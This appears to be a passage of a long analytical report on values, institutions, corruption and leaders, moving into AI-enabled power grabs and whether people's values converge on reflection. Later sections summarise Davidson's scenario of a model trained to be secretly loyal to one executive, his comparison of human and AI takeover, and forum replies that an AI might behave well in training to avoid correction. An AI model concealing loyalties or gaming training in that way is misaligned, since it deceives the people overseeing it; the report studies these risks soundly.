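The office settles where this equals *s*, at either about 3 percent or about 97 percent. (The two are also equal at 50 percent, but from there the slightest disturbance sends the office toward one of the other levels.) So two offices can hire the same kind of people and have the same salaries and penalties, but almost nobody takes bribes in one and almost everybody does in the other. Moral costs average about 156 in the honest office and about 44 in the corrupt one. A researcher who compared the two might easily attribute the whole difference to the clerks' values, while another who knew that the clerks were interchangeable when they were hired might rule out values as an explanation.

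Suppose the corrupt office introduces an expected penalty worth 20. After four months, 58 percent of the clerks still take bribes, and after five months 37 percent do. If the office drops the penalty after four months, bribery climbs back to 97 percent, but if it drops the penalty after five months instead, bribery keeps falling and settles at 3 percent.

It makes little sense to divide the credit for that fall between the penalty and conscience. If moral costs had stayed at an average of 44, the penalty would only have cut bribery from 97 percent to 89 percent, but moral costs wouldn't have changed at all without the penalty. Lewontin made the same point with two men building a wall, where one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

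The result depends on how strongly clerks respond to each other. If the 120 were below about 75, the office would have only one resting point, whatever its penalties.

The evidence that institutions shape people's values is mixed. In Abeler and colleagues' experiments, people lied no more when they expected strangers to lie, although coworkers may have more influence. A clerk could also take more bribes in a corrupt office because he feels safer there, which would have the same effect on the office even though his values hadn't changed.

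### Do incentives come first?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put incentives first in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). As Kazeev and Phan summarise their view, a small elite designs institutions to extract wealth from everyone else, and the institutions last because they profit the people who control them. In such a country, someone who thinks that one person's gain is always another's loss is right about their situation, and someone who trusts strangers is likely to lose money. On this view, distrust and favouritism are mostly symptoms of the institutions, and lecturing people about honesty would achieve little as long as the same elite stayed in control.

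The German case supports this view about which came first, since the occupying powers set up the institutions and people's opinions followed. The penalty in New York also supports it, because it worked within weeks, too soon for the diplomats' values to have improved.

But if people's views simply followed their current incentives, the gap between East and West Germans should have closed soon after reunification, at least after accounting for economic differences. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier's 2001 model helps explain why it might not have. In the model, parents try to pass their values on to their children. If they fail, the child copies someone from the wider population.

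Suppose 30 percent of adults are scrupulous, and each parent has a 50 percent chance of passing on their own disposition to a child, who otherwise copies a random adult. A scrupulous parent's child then has a 65 percent chance of being scrupulous (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), and any other child has a 15 percent chance (0.5 × 0.3). In the next generation, 30 percent of people are again scrupulous (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15). The share can therefore stay the same long after the institution that first made people scrupulous has disappeared.

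Parents in a minority may also try harder, because their children are less likely to pick up the same values from anyone else. If scrupulous parents succeed in passing on their values 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, the scrupulous share rises from 30 to about 34 percent in one generation. As the minority grows, its parents can try less hard, so both groups can persist. The model gives a reason to expect lasting differences in values even among people who live under the same rules. It fits the signs that Germans born after reunification inherited opinions from their parents, though they could also have copied eastern teachers and neighbours.

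Kazeev and Phan also cite older legacies. Descendants of African populations that suffered heavily from the slave trades report less trust in others today, and Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more civic cooperation. However, trust is partly a belief about other people, and distrust may persist because it is still justified.

Kazeev and Phan also consider the objection that they rely too much on Acemoglu and Robinson. Jeffrey Sachs thinks geography limits how far a country's institutions can develop, and Joel Mokyr thinks ideas did more than political institutions to make the modern world rich. Kazeev and Phan reply that their argument doesn't depend on what started a vicious circle, only on values now helping to keep it going. That is a fair reply, but it leaves out how much values help, which a reformer with a limited budget would want to know before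 choosing between more auditors and better civics lessons.

### Small differences that institutions hide

If East and West Germans eventually come to hold the same opinions about the state, it will be partly because they have lived under the same institutions. Someone who saw a survey showing no gap, without knowing this history, might mistake it for evidence that Germans naturally agree. Different institutions could make their opinions diverge again. Other values on which people now differ little may also depend on shared institutions.

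An institution can also depend on values whose importance is hard to see while they last. In the honest office, 3 percent of the clerks accept bribes. If every clerk's moral cost falls by 10, perhaps because the office has stopped training new staff in its traditions, bribery rises to 11 percent and stays there. If moral costs fall by another 10, more clerks take bribes each month because more of their colleagues did the month before, until nearly all of them do. The two falls total only two thirds of a standard deviation, and after the first one the director could reasonably have thought the office had a minor problem.

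## Does it matter whose values prevail when a few people hold power?

In the honest office, the 3 percent of clerks who take bribes do limited damage because each handles only a few permits. If one of them became director and could close the audit department, the damage would be much greater. No one's values would have changed, but one person could now act on their own values without anyone else's agreement.

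In the original example, clerks' moral costs average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and 2.3 percent of clerks would take a bribe for a net gain of 40. If 100 clerks each control one permit, they sell 2.3 permits on average. If one randomly chosen clerk controls all 100, that clerk has a 97.7 percent chance of selling none and a 2.3 percent chance of selling them all. The average is still 2.3, but a town can cope with two or three permits sold for bribes much more easily than with a hundred.

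### How many people have to agree?

The next table gives the chance that a single harmful act happens under different decision rules, assuming that everyone faces the same net gain and decides independently.

| Who decides | Net gain 40 | Net gain 100 | Net gain 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Any one of 100 people, acting alone | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
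| Whichever of the 100 has the lowest moral cost | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| At least two people out of three | 0.15% | 50% | 99.8% |
| A majority of the 100 | Almost 0% | 46% | Almost 100% |

If any one of 100 people can act alone, and each refuses with probability 0.977, the probability that someone acts is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. The probability is the same if the person with the lowest moral cost among the 100 becomes ruler. That person's moral cost is about 25 on average, so we should expect them to act when the net gain is 40.

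The result in the second row depends almost entirely on how much consciences vary. If the standard deviation were 15 instead of 30, the chance that someone out of 100 acts at a net gain of 40 would fall from 90 percent to 0.3 percent. The same spread of values would be harmless under a majority vote, where the chance of action is practically zero with either standard deviation.

Majority voting protects people only from failings that are rare. At a net gain of 160, almost everyone would do the harmful act, and a majority is even more likely to approve it than one person is to do it. Requiring everyone's consent has a different drawback, which is that one person can block something good. If 2.3 percent of people would block a useful reform for their own profit, a reform that needs the approval of all 100 voters has only a 10 percent chance of passing.

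The protection from a majority vote also depends on people deciding independently, and group pressure makes them decide together. Suppose that on one occasion in twenty, an emergency or a persuasive leader lowers everybody's moral cost by 70. At a net gain of 40, 63 percent of people would then act, and a majority of the 100 would almost certainly agree to. Over all occasions, the majority would do the harmful act about 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for one randomly chosen person. A hundred voters would be barely safer than one. (Pressure can work the other way too, as it did when fellow teachers in Milgram's experiment refused to continue.)

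### When leaders die in office

People have long disputed whether real rulers matter this much. Tolstoy thought so-called great men had hardly any influence on events, while Thomas Carlyle thought a few of them largely made history. Comparing how countries do under different leaders can't easily settle the dispute, because a bad economy may cause a leader to lose office.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which might be a response to conditions in the country, and found 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data on economic growth.

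For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth in most countries is so erratic that two five-year averages will usually differ anyway, so they tested whether the changes around these deaths were larger than we would expect from the country's ordinary ups and downs. The variance of the changes was 1.312 times what it would have been if leaders made no difference.

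We can convert that ratio into the size of a leader's effect. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year, so the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is roughly

6 × √((1.312 − 1)/5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

After ten years, that would make a country about 16 percent richer. The calculation assumes that a leader and their successor are no more alike than two leaders picked at random. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

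The deaths didn't raise or lower growth on average, since some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one. One of the largest changes was in Mozambique, where income per person shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. In many of the other cases growth hardly changed. The evidence that leaders affect growth is reasonably convincing but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, one of the two main tests would give a result this strong about 6 percent of the time and the other about 2 percent. As a check, Jones and Olken shifted the dates of the deaths back by five years and found nothing unusual.

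Leaders' effect on economic growth seems to come from countries where little restrains them. Among the 29 autocrats, one standard deviation of leader quality corresponded to about 2.1 percentage points of annual growth. Jones and Olken detected no effect among the 22 democratic leaders. The effect was strong for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties but did not appear for the 15 who ruled with them.

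We would expect this contrast if institutions determine how much one person's qualities matter, but it could have other causes. With only twenty-two deaths, the study could have missed a moderate effect in democracies. Elections may also produce successors who resemble their predecessors, in which case growth would change little after a death even if each leader had a lot of influence.

Growth is also an indirect measure of a leader's values. Machel nationalised all private land, and his successor moved towards free markets. Both may have wanted Mozambicans to prosper but disagreed about how. Jones and Olken found that changes of leader affected inflation, especially in autocracies. They found no unusual changes in armed conflict, where a leader's conscience might matter more, though wars are rare enough that the study could easily have missed an effect. Their study is good evidence that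 it matters who rules an autocracy, but it can't separate the effects of a leader's values from those of skill or beliefs.

### Can we tell which leaders were good?

A voter or a general who wants to keep bad leaders out of power has to judge particular people, which is harder than showing that leaders matter. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to growth. For 602 of the 646 leaders with complete data and at least three years in office, the contribution couldn't be distinguished from zero.

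The main difficulty in judging leaders by economic growth is luck. In the autocracies studied, leaders' true contributions to growth had a standard deviation of about 1.35 percentage points a year, while other factors made growth vary by about 5 points from year to year. Over a five-year term, those factors still move average growth by about 2.2 points (5/√5), which is more than most leaders do. In simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office produced a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 points from assuming that all leaders were equally good.

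Seretse Khama of Botswana ranks as the best leader for growth, which fits his reputation, but some of the other results are surprising. Deng Xiaoping's contribution isn't statistically significant, partly because China also grew fast under most of its other leaders. Eisenhower and Nixon are both listed as bad for growth, partly because Europe was growing so quickly at the time.

Easterly and Pennings's method assumes that leaders matter, and their estimate of how much leaders differ is close to that of Jones and Olken. But they found less support for the contrast between autocracies and democracies. Leader quality varied somewhat more in autocracies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 44 leaders whose contribution to growth could be distinguished from zero, 16 led established democracies. That is a larger share than in the full sample, because growth in democracies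 is less erratic and a leader's effect is easier to see.

### Dark traits and high office

Historians can judge a ruler's character by his conduct as well as by growth rates. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have been highly narcissistic and to have enjoyed cruelty. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and repeatedly watched a film of their deaths. Althaus and Baumann argue that such people gain power often enough, and do enough harm with it, to make keeping them out worth the effort.

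People high in dark traits might be overrepresented among leaders for two reasons. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to want power more than other people do, and ruthlessness and skill at manipulation may help them get it. If 2 percent of people were dangerously high in these traits, and each of them were five times as likely as anyone else to reach high office, they would make up about 9 percent of the people who hold it.

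Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They add that political instability or an extreme ideology might explain both why a cruel leader came to power and why so many people died. In favour of their view, they mention rulers of fairly autocratic regimes who did comparatively well by their subjects, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain. But two or three examples on each side are too few to show how much of the harm came from the rulers' personalities.

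They would like psychologists to develop tests for dark traits that people can't fake. If 9 percent of candidates are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of them while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of the others, about 1 percent of those who pass would be dangerous. If the test catches only half of the dangerous candidates, that share would be about 5 percent. Today's tests may be closer to the second case, because clever candidates can easily fake them. A government could also misuse such a test by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

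### Selection, corruption and missing restraints

Dark traits are only one possible explanation for a ruler's bad behavior. Power could attract people who already had little conscience, weaken the conscience of anyone who holds it, or remove the penalties that used to restrain an ordinary person.

Suppose that an official could gain 150 by plundering the treasury, and that the expected penalty is 110. The net gain is 40, and an official with a moral cost of 100 leaves the money alone. There are three ways we might end up with a ruler who takes it:

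- **Selection:** the post goes to someone whose moral cost was already 30.
- **Corruption:** the post goes to someone with a moral cost of 100, and years of flattery and getting their own way reduce it to 30.
- **Missing restraints:** the ruler's moral cost stays at 100, but nobody can punish a ruler, so the net gain rises to 150.

The treasury is empty in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A test for dark traits would help only with selection. A limit on terms in office might help with corruption, if the change is slow. Neither would help much if the problem is missing restraints, because about 95 percent of people would take the money at a net gain of 150.

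The dice-rolling study of students in Bangalore is some evidence of selection, though the studies in Denmark and Russia found the opposite. The sudden fall in diplomats' parking violations in New York suggests that missing restraints mattered a lot.

The evidence that power corrupts people is harder to interpret. If power made rulers steadily worse, economic growth should tend to improve more after the death of a long-serving leader. Jones and Olken found that a leader's time in office didn't predict how growth changed after the leader died. But a ruler could become crueller without damaging the economy, or could become corrupt in the first few months and stay that way.

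Rulers who didn't compete for power would be a better test of whether selection explains how rulers behave. Althaus and Baumann note that people chosen by lot, or born to the throne, should be as likely to have dark traits as anyone else. If hereditary kings with unlimited power behaved as badly as dictators who fought their way to power, selection couldn't be the main explanation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because princes have unusual upbringings and dictators usually have more enemies.

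### Ruling without other people's help

Even dictators have needed other people to collect taxes and serve as soldiers, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-assisted seizures of power at the research organisation Forethought, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials and simply follow instructions, a ruler no longer has to worry about what people think.

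He expects this could happen first inside an AI company. Hundreds of people now help build a leading model, and some would probably notice and object if one person tried to make it serve their own interests. Once AI systems can do the research, the head of the company might be able to tell them what values the next model should have, with no other human involved. The new model could then be secretly loyal to that one person while appearing to serve everyone.

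This would move the decision from one of the last rows of the earlier table to one of the first three. An order that needs the support of 51 out of 100 officers will practically never succeed if they decide independently at a net gain of 40. Real officers offer much less protection than that, as Reserve Police Battalion 101 showed. But some of its men did step out, and an army of obedient machines wouldn't include anyone like them.

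Davidson also mentions measures that could make a seizure of power less likely. Humans could still oversee each team's work after AI systems take over the research, and the company could publish its risk assessments, including those of the risk from its own staff. Both would increase the number of people who have to go along with a seizure.

### A human takeover or an AI takeover?

If an AI company fails to control its systems, the AI might take over instead. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares the two outcomes. Davidson calls the essay a rough research note and says he isn't confident in its conclusions.

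He first compares an average AI system with an average person. The AI systems of early 2025 seemed to him nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. He thinks this results from how they learn. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI system much more closely than a parent can watch a child.

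An AI or a person that seizes power is unlikely to have average values. Davidson suggests that we know roughly how much people's values vary, since nearly everyone likes happiness, games, love and friendship, whereas an AI system's values could be almost anything. So even if AI systems have better values than people on average, the ones that seize power might be worse than the people who would.

AI systems could have better values than people on average, yet those that seize power could have worse values than the people who do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that values are normally distributed on a scale where higher is better. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If only those below −2 would seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −2.9.

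Davidson then points out that whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI system might want people to flourish and still take over because its developers failed to make it accept human control. Suppose that in the example the same proportions as before seize power, 2.3 percent of people and 6.7 percent of AI systems, but they are now those with the least respect for other people's control. If this respect has a correlation of 0.5 with how good their values are, the values of the people who take over average about −1.2 and those of the AI systems about −0.9, so a human takeover is now worse. With these numbers, an AI takeover is worse if the correlation is above about two thirds. Nobody knows what the correlation would be for real AI systems.

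Davidson also thinks the variation among people is a reason to fear a human takeover. He writes that humans "still vary massively in how moral they are", and expects someone who seizes power to be self-obsessed and high in dark traits. This is consistent with his remark that human values vary little, because there he was comparing people with AI systems, much as Yudkowsky's dot represents people relative to all possible minds. Davidson also thinks a human is more likely than an AI system to be vengeful or sadistic.

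He gives some reasons why an AI takeover might be worse than a human one. People often behave badly to get ahead, and a ruler with complete security and enormous wealth would have less reason to. Developers may also train future AI systems mainly on tasks such as programming, with automatic rewards for completing them. Systems trained this way might use the world's resources for something no human would value. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

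### Replies to Davidson

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum, discussed his essay in a thread also called *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Several thought he was too optimistic about AI. They argued that an AI system that understood its situation would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because it would want to get rewarded and avoid correction, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do with power. One reader said that AI systems haven't faced the temptations that people face, and would probably behave much as people do if they had the same opportunities.

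A reader also replied that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone than a human one, because almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct, while an AI system with strange goals might have no use for people. A sceptic answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed the cooperation of millions of Germans, and if he could have replaced them all with machines he preferred, he might have killed nearly everyone. The first reader thought even this would be very different from extinction, because survivors could one day build something better.

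They also disagreed about whether a human ruler would want other people around. Most of what people want, beyond their physical needs, involves other people's love, respect or fear. A ruler who wants these things has a reason to keep people alive, though that is less reassuring if the ruler wants to be feared. The sceptic added that a ruler might come to prefer AI companions, who could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human.

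A more hopeful argument is that most people would be decent enough. If one person controlled an obedient and extremely capable AI, they could improve everybody's life by telling it to, while giving up almost nothing themselves. They would only have to be a little more inclined to help people than to hurt them. And unlike every ruler so far, they wouldn't have to fear being overthrown. On this view, a rather selfish person could still produce a very good future, and the main danger is the rare sadist.

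In the coin example at the start of this report, someone who valued a stranger's coin even slightly less than their own kept all 100, because each coin was worth as much to them as the last. One participant in the LessWrong thread instead used a model in which doubling a person's wealth always makes them better off by the same amount. Suppose a ruler values everyone else's combined wealth in the same way, but gives it only a hundredth of the weight they give their own. The ruler then does best, by their own values, by giving away about 1 percent of everything. If AI had made the world a thousand times richer, that 1 percent would be ten times the world's total wealth today.

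However, the participant who brought up the model used it to explain why people in rich countries keep wanting more and share little with strangers. The calculation also covers only wealth. Abundant wealth won't stop a ruler from hurting people to gain obedience or to make everyone live by the rules of one religion. That ruler might give every family a mansion and still decide whom their children may marry.

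## Would people still agree after long reflection and with far greater power?

People's *values on reflection* are what they would value after learning more and working out the conflicts among their present values. For example, a ruler who decides whom everyone's children may marry might decide to stop after learning more about the families. If everyone's values on reflection were nearly the same, it would matter much less who controlled a very powerful AI system, as long as the system followed those values rather than its owner's present ones.

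### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building an AI system on this idea. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A has done what he said, but not what he would have said if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses the term *volition* for what Fred would have asked for with that knowledge.

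He wanted the AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole by predicting what people would want if several things about them changed:

- They would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes.
- They would think faster and better.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.
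- They would have grown up further together, arguing with and influencing each other, instead of each reflecting alone.

The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agreed, taking into account how strong and clear they were as well as how many people shared them. A weak and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant, much wiser selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

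Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that people wouldn't agree, though critics sometimes say his proposal assumes they would. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down. He also worried that only 20 percent of people might be kind on reflection. The other 80 percent could then let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule wouldn't harm the people who allowed it. He thought most people probably wish to be better than they are, but admitted that his intuition about this was worthless as evidence.

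One safeguard he considered was a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. He refused to write a list of rights into the system because he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten.

Reflection should settle disagreements like the one about the boxes, but it is less likely to settle who gets what. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that switch on and off. Both could get what they want, but two hunter-gatherers who each wanted to be chief could not, just as the two clerks could not both get the same post. Reflection would help only if one of them came to care less about being chief.

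### Are people a danger to each other's values?

Yudkowsky also argues that value is fragile, meaning that a future without just one of the things people care about could be worth almost nothing. If future beings couldn't get bored, they might relive one perfect experience forever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in a machine that simulates happiness. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities, and argues that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. Yudkowsky seems to think small errors are dangerous too, because he expects an AI with a slightly altered definition of happiness to produce much less of what makes happiness worthwhile.

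The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asked what this would imply about human beings. His challenge goes roughly like this:

1. If an agent reshapes the future as thoroughly as it can to fit slightly wrong values, the result will be nearly worthless.
2. Some agent will probably become powerful enough to do this.
3. People's values differ at least slightly, and may still differ after reflection.
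4. So a future that one person shaped this thoroughly would be nearly worthless to almost everybody else.

People would then be "paperclippers" to each other, after the imaginary AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips.

Carlsmith calls the idea that people would converge on reflection a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside a happiness machine, although Yudkowsky uses both as examples of how a future could lose its value. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss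 and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI's values would go astray as it reflected, because nothing corrects values the way the world corrects false beliefs. Someone who misjudges the strength of a bridge, for example, eventually sees it collapse. Without similar correction, a mind that resolves its own contradictions could end up with almost any values, depending on the ones it started with. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to people. People start out much closer to each other than to an AI, but he asks how close is close enough.

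Carlsmith doesn't think we should distrust even our future selves because a good book might slightly change their values, though this reasoning, followed all the way, implies that we should. He says Yudkowsky doesn't think so either. Carlsmith thinks the premises can be questioned in many ways, and he expects that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip-maximizing AI. He also suspects that much of the danger in the imagined scenario comes from any single agent having that much power, whatever its values.

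### When familiar cases hide a difference

The fourth step depends on whether people who agree now would disagree about extremes. Scott Alexander, who thinks people's values differ only weakly in ordinary politics, has argued that moral theories do diverge at extremes. Under almost all of them, we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases. But a utilitarian who took their theory to an extreme might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a believer who did the same might have everyone sing hymns for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

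Alexander compares this to the trains around San Francisco. From Balboa Park to West Oakland, a passenger can take any line, because they all go the same way. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

We can see the problem in a small example. Suppose a society can have *x* units of pleasure and *y* units of freedom, and four people value the result as follows:

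- A values it at *x* + 0.9*y*.
- B values it at 0.9*x* + *y*.
- C values it at √(*xy*), so either good is worthless without the other.
- D values it at *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4. Like C, D needs both, but D puts a bit more weight on pleasure.

All four prefer 30 units each of pleasure and freedom to 20 of each, and 40 of each to 30. If the two goods had always risen and fallen together, these people would never have disagreed. Suppose one of them gets to divide 100 units between the two goods. The table shows how much each person gets, as a percentage of the best they could have had.

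| Who decides | Pleasure and freedom | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and 0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0 and 100 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 50 and 50 | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| D | 60 and 40 | 96% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

A and B choose opposite extremes, but neither loses much when the other decides, because each regards the two goods as close substitutes. C gets nothing if A decides, while A keeps 95 percent if C decides.

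Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile amounts to saying that most people resemble C, with more than two goods they can't do without. They would then be vulnerable to an AI that ignored one of those goods, but not to someone like D, who needs the same goods in slightly different proportions. So value could be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense even if most differences between people did little harm.

Carlsmith quotes Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, as noting that we could call human faces fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But AI systems that learn to produce pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Similarly, each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole component of value, which is a very particular kind of small change. If people mostly differ in degree, as Tooby and Cosmides expected, they are more like C and D than like A and C. Carlsmith's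 friends are a reason to doubt this, because they seem to need no contact with reality at all.

People could find out which kind of difference they have before anyone gains absolute power, but researchers would have to ask them how much of one good they would accept in place of another. Given a choice between 40 units of pleasure with 10 of freedom and 24 units of each, A and B would take the first and C and D the second. Value surveys wouldn't reveal this difference, because they ask how important pleasure and freedom are.

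Alignment researchers use the term *extremal Goodhart* for cases where two measures are correlated in familiar situations but not in extreme ones. Suppose two people's ratings of possible futures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. One person's favourite out of a million futures will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean by their own ratings. If the correlation holds even for such unusual futures, the other person will on average rate that future 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, only about a tenth lower than they would rate their own favourite. If the correlation disappears at the extremes, the other person may do no better than with a future picked at random. Carlsmith accepts that people who worry about fragile values need to say much more about when and why the correlation would break down.

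### Do people need to care about each other?

Readers of Carlsmith's essay debated how much people's concern for each other matters. One argued that if we should fear adding powerful beings with different values to the world, we should also fear population growth, since every new person has somewhat different values and reduces our share of power. But he doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than one with 8 billion.

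Another reader replied that most people care about each other for their own sake, and that new people are welcome partly for that reason. He thought the roughly 1 percent who would lie and steal whenever it benefited them already do a lot of damage, and he dreaded a world in which 90 percent were like that. The defender of population growth answered that most people are already largely selfish and that society works anyway, because bakers sell bread to earn a living and even selfish people usually have good reason to obey the law and protect their reputations.

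That answer works for people who need customers and fear getting caught, but less well for others. In the dice experiments, people lied much less than they could have even though nobody could catch them, so prudence alone doesn't explain their behavior. And a ruler whose machines produce the food doesn't depend on keeping customers.

A third reader imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. These completely selfish people could still agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. The example shows that selfish people can share power sensibly if they make the agreement before anyone has control, because someone who already controlled all the food would have no reason to agree.

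People's values might also include a direct concern that others get what they want. Suppose A adds a tenth of C's score to their own when dividing the 100 units. A then chooses about 85 units of pleasure and 15 of freedom. C gets 35 out of a possible 50 instead of nothing, and A gives up only 1.5 out of 100. This modest concern protects C without making A's other values any more like C's. The reader who suggested it as a source of hope thought it would plausibly, though not obviously, survive reflection.

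### Values that reflection may not remove

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus, who earlier wrote with Baumann about malevolent rulers, explains why he worries most about dark traits and ideological fanaticism, and less about plain selfishness. By fanaticism he means things like absolute certainty, a ban on questioning the creed, and hatred of outsiders.

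The first is that malevolent and fanatical people may refuse to change. Some people with strong dark traits would get rid of them if they could, but others regard empathy as a weakness and would choose to stay as they are. Yudkowsky has suggested that even a psychopath shares our moral outlook if, fully informed, he would take a pill to cure himself. But Yudkowsky allowed that some psychopaths might refuse it. Fanatics often treat doubt as evil, so they might never reflect, or might allow only reflection that was certain to confirm their creed. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI, expects some people to want an AI that promotes their religion and never questions it.

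The second reason is that such people may want others to suffer, sadists for pleasure and fanatics because they think that sinners or traitors deserve it. In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22 percent of religious participants agreed, at least tentatively, that if hell didn't exist, "we should create hell in order to punish all the sinners". This is weak evidence of how many people would actually create hell, because the survey was a pilot and agreeing had no consequences. Some participants may also have agreed because they believe that God wants sinners punished, a belief they could later reject. Althaus considers this possibility, but thinks that some fanatics might instead use their AI to make the world match their beliefs.

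The difference between selfishness and cruelty also affects whether bargaining would work. If the most efficient way to train AI systems made them suffer, a selfish ruler might accept payment to use a slightly less efficient method, while a ruler who valued the suffering would demand far more or refuse.

### Convergence or a bargain

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether people could reach a very good future by coming to agree, or by trading with each other if they didn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But health is useful to nearly everybody, whatever else they want. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants can both support a cure for malaria. Once every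 disease has a cure, the first might want to turn people into beings who feel constant bliss and hardly want anything, which the second would regret.

They compare moral reflection to a walk. If two people set off from the same spot in directions that differ by 10 degrees, they are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws people back together. Good arguments might, and so might AI advisers that could correct people's factual mistakes and point out errors in their reasoning.

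But people might not take the advice. Suppose that after countless years of ethical thought, a man would see no reason to favour his wife over a stranger. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that learning this would lead many people to change their plans for a partner's birthday present. They suspect most people would find such a wise version of themselves alien and undesirable, or wouldn't see the point of the exercise.

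MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, people might all discover them but find them too strange to act on. If there aren't, people have less reason to converge on the same values. They therefore find it fairly implausible that humans would converge with each other but not with AI systems or aliens. They think it more likely that hardly anyone would converge, or that arguments or experience would lead many kinds of minds to similar values. If they are right, being human does little by itself to make people's values agree after reflection.

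This conclusion depends on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. The assumption fits someone who wants as many copies as possible of one exact experience. It fits C and D less well, because they can disagree about the ideal mixture and each still get 98 percent of what they want.

They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose one group wants a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and another wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies we can reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could also create beings who have both. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of what it could be to 5–10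 percent.

People with similar values may find it harder to trade. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Either could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who mainly wants to protect nature. Bargaining can also make things worse if people use threats. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover paid.

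Great wealth might make people more willing to compromise, because they soon run out of things to buy for themselves. But billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, yet they give away only about $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence about people who might be millions of times richer, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

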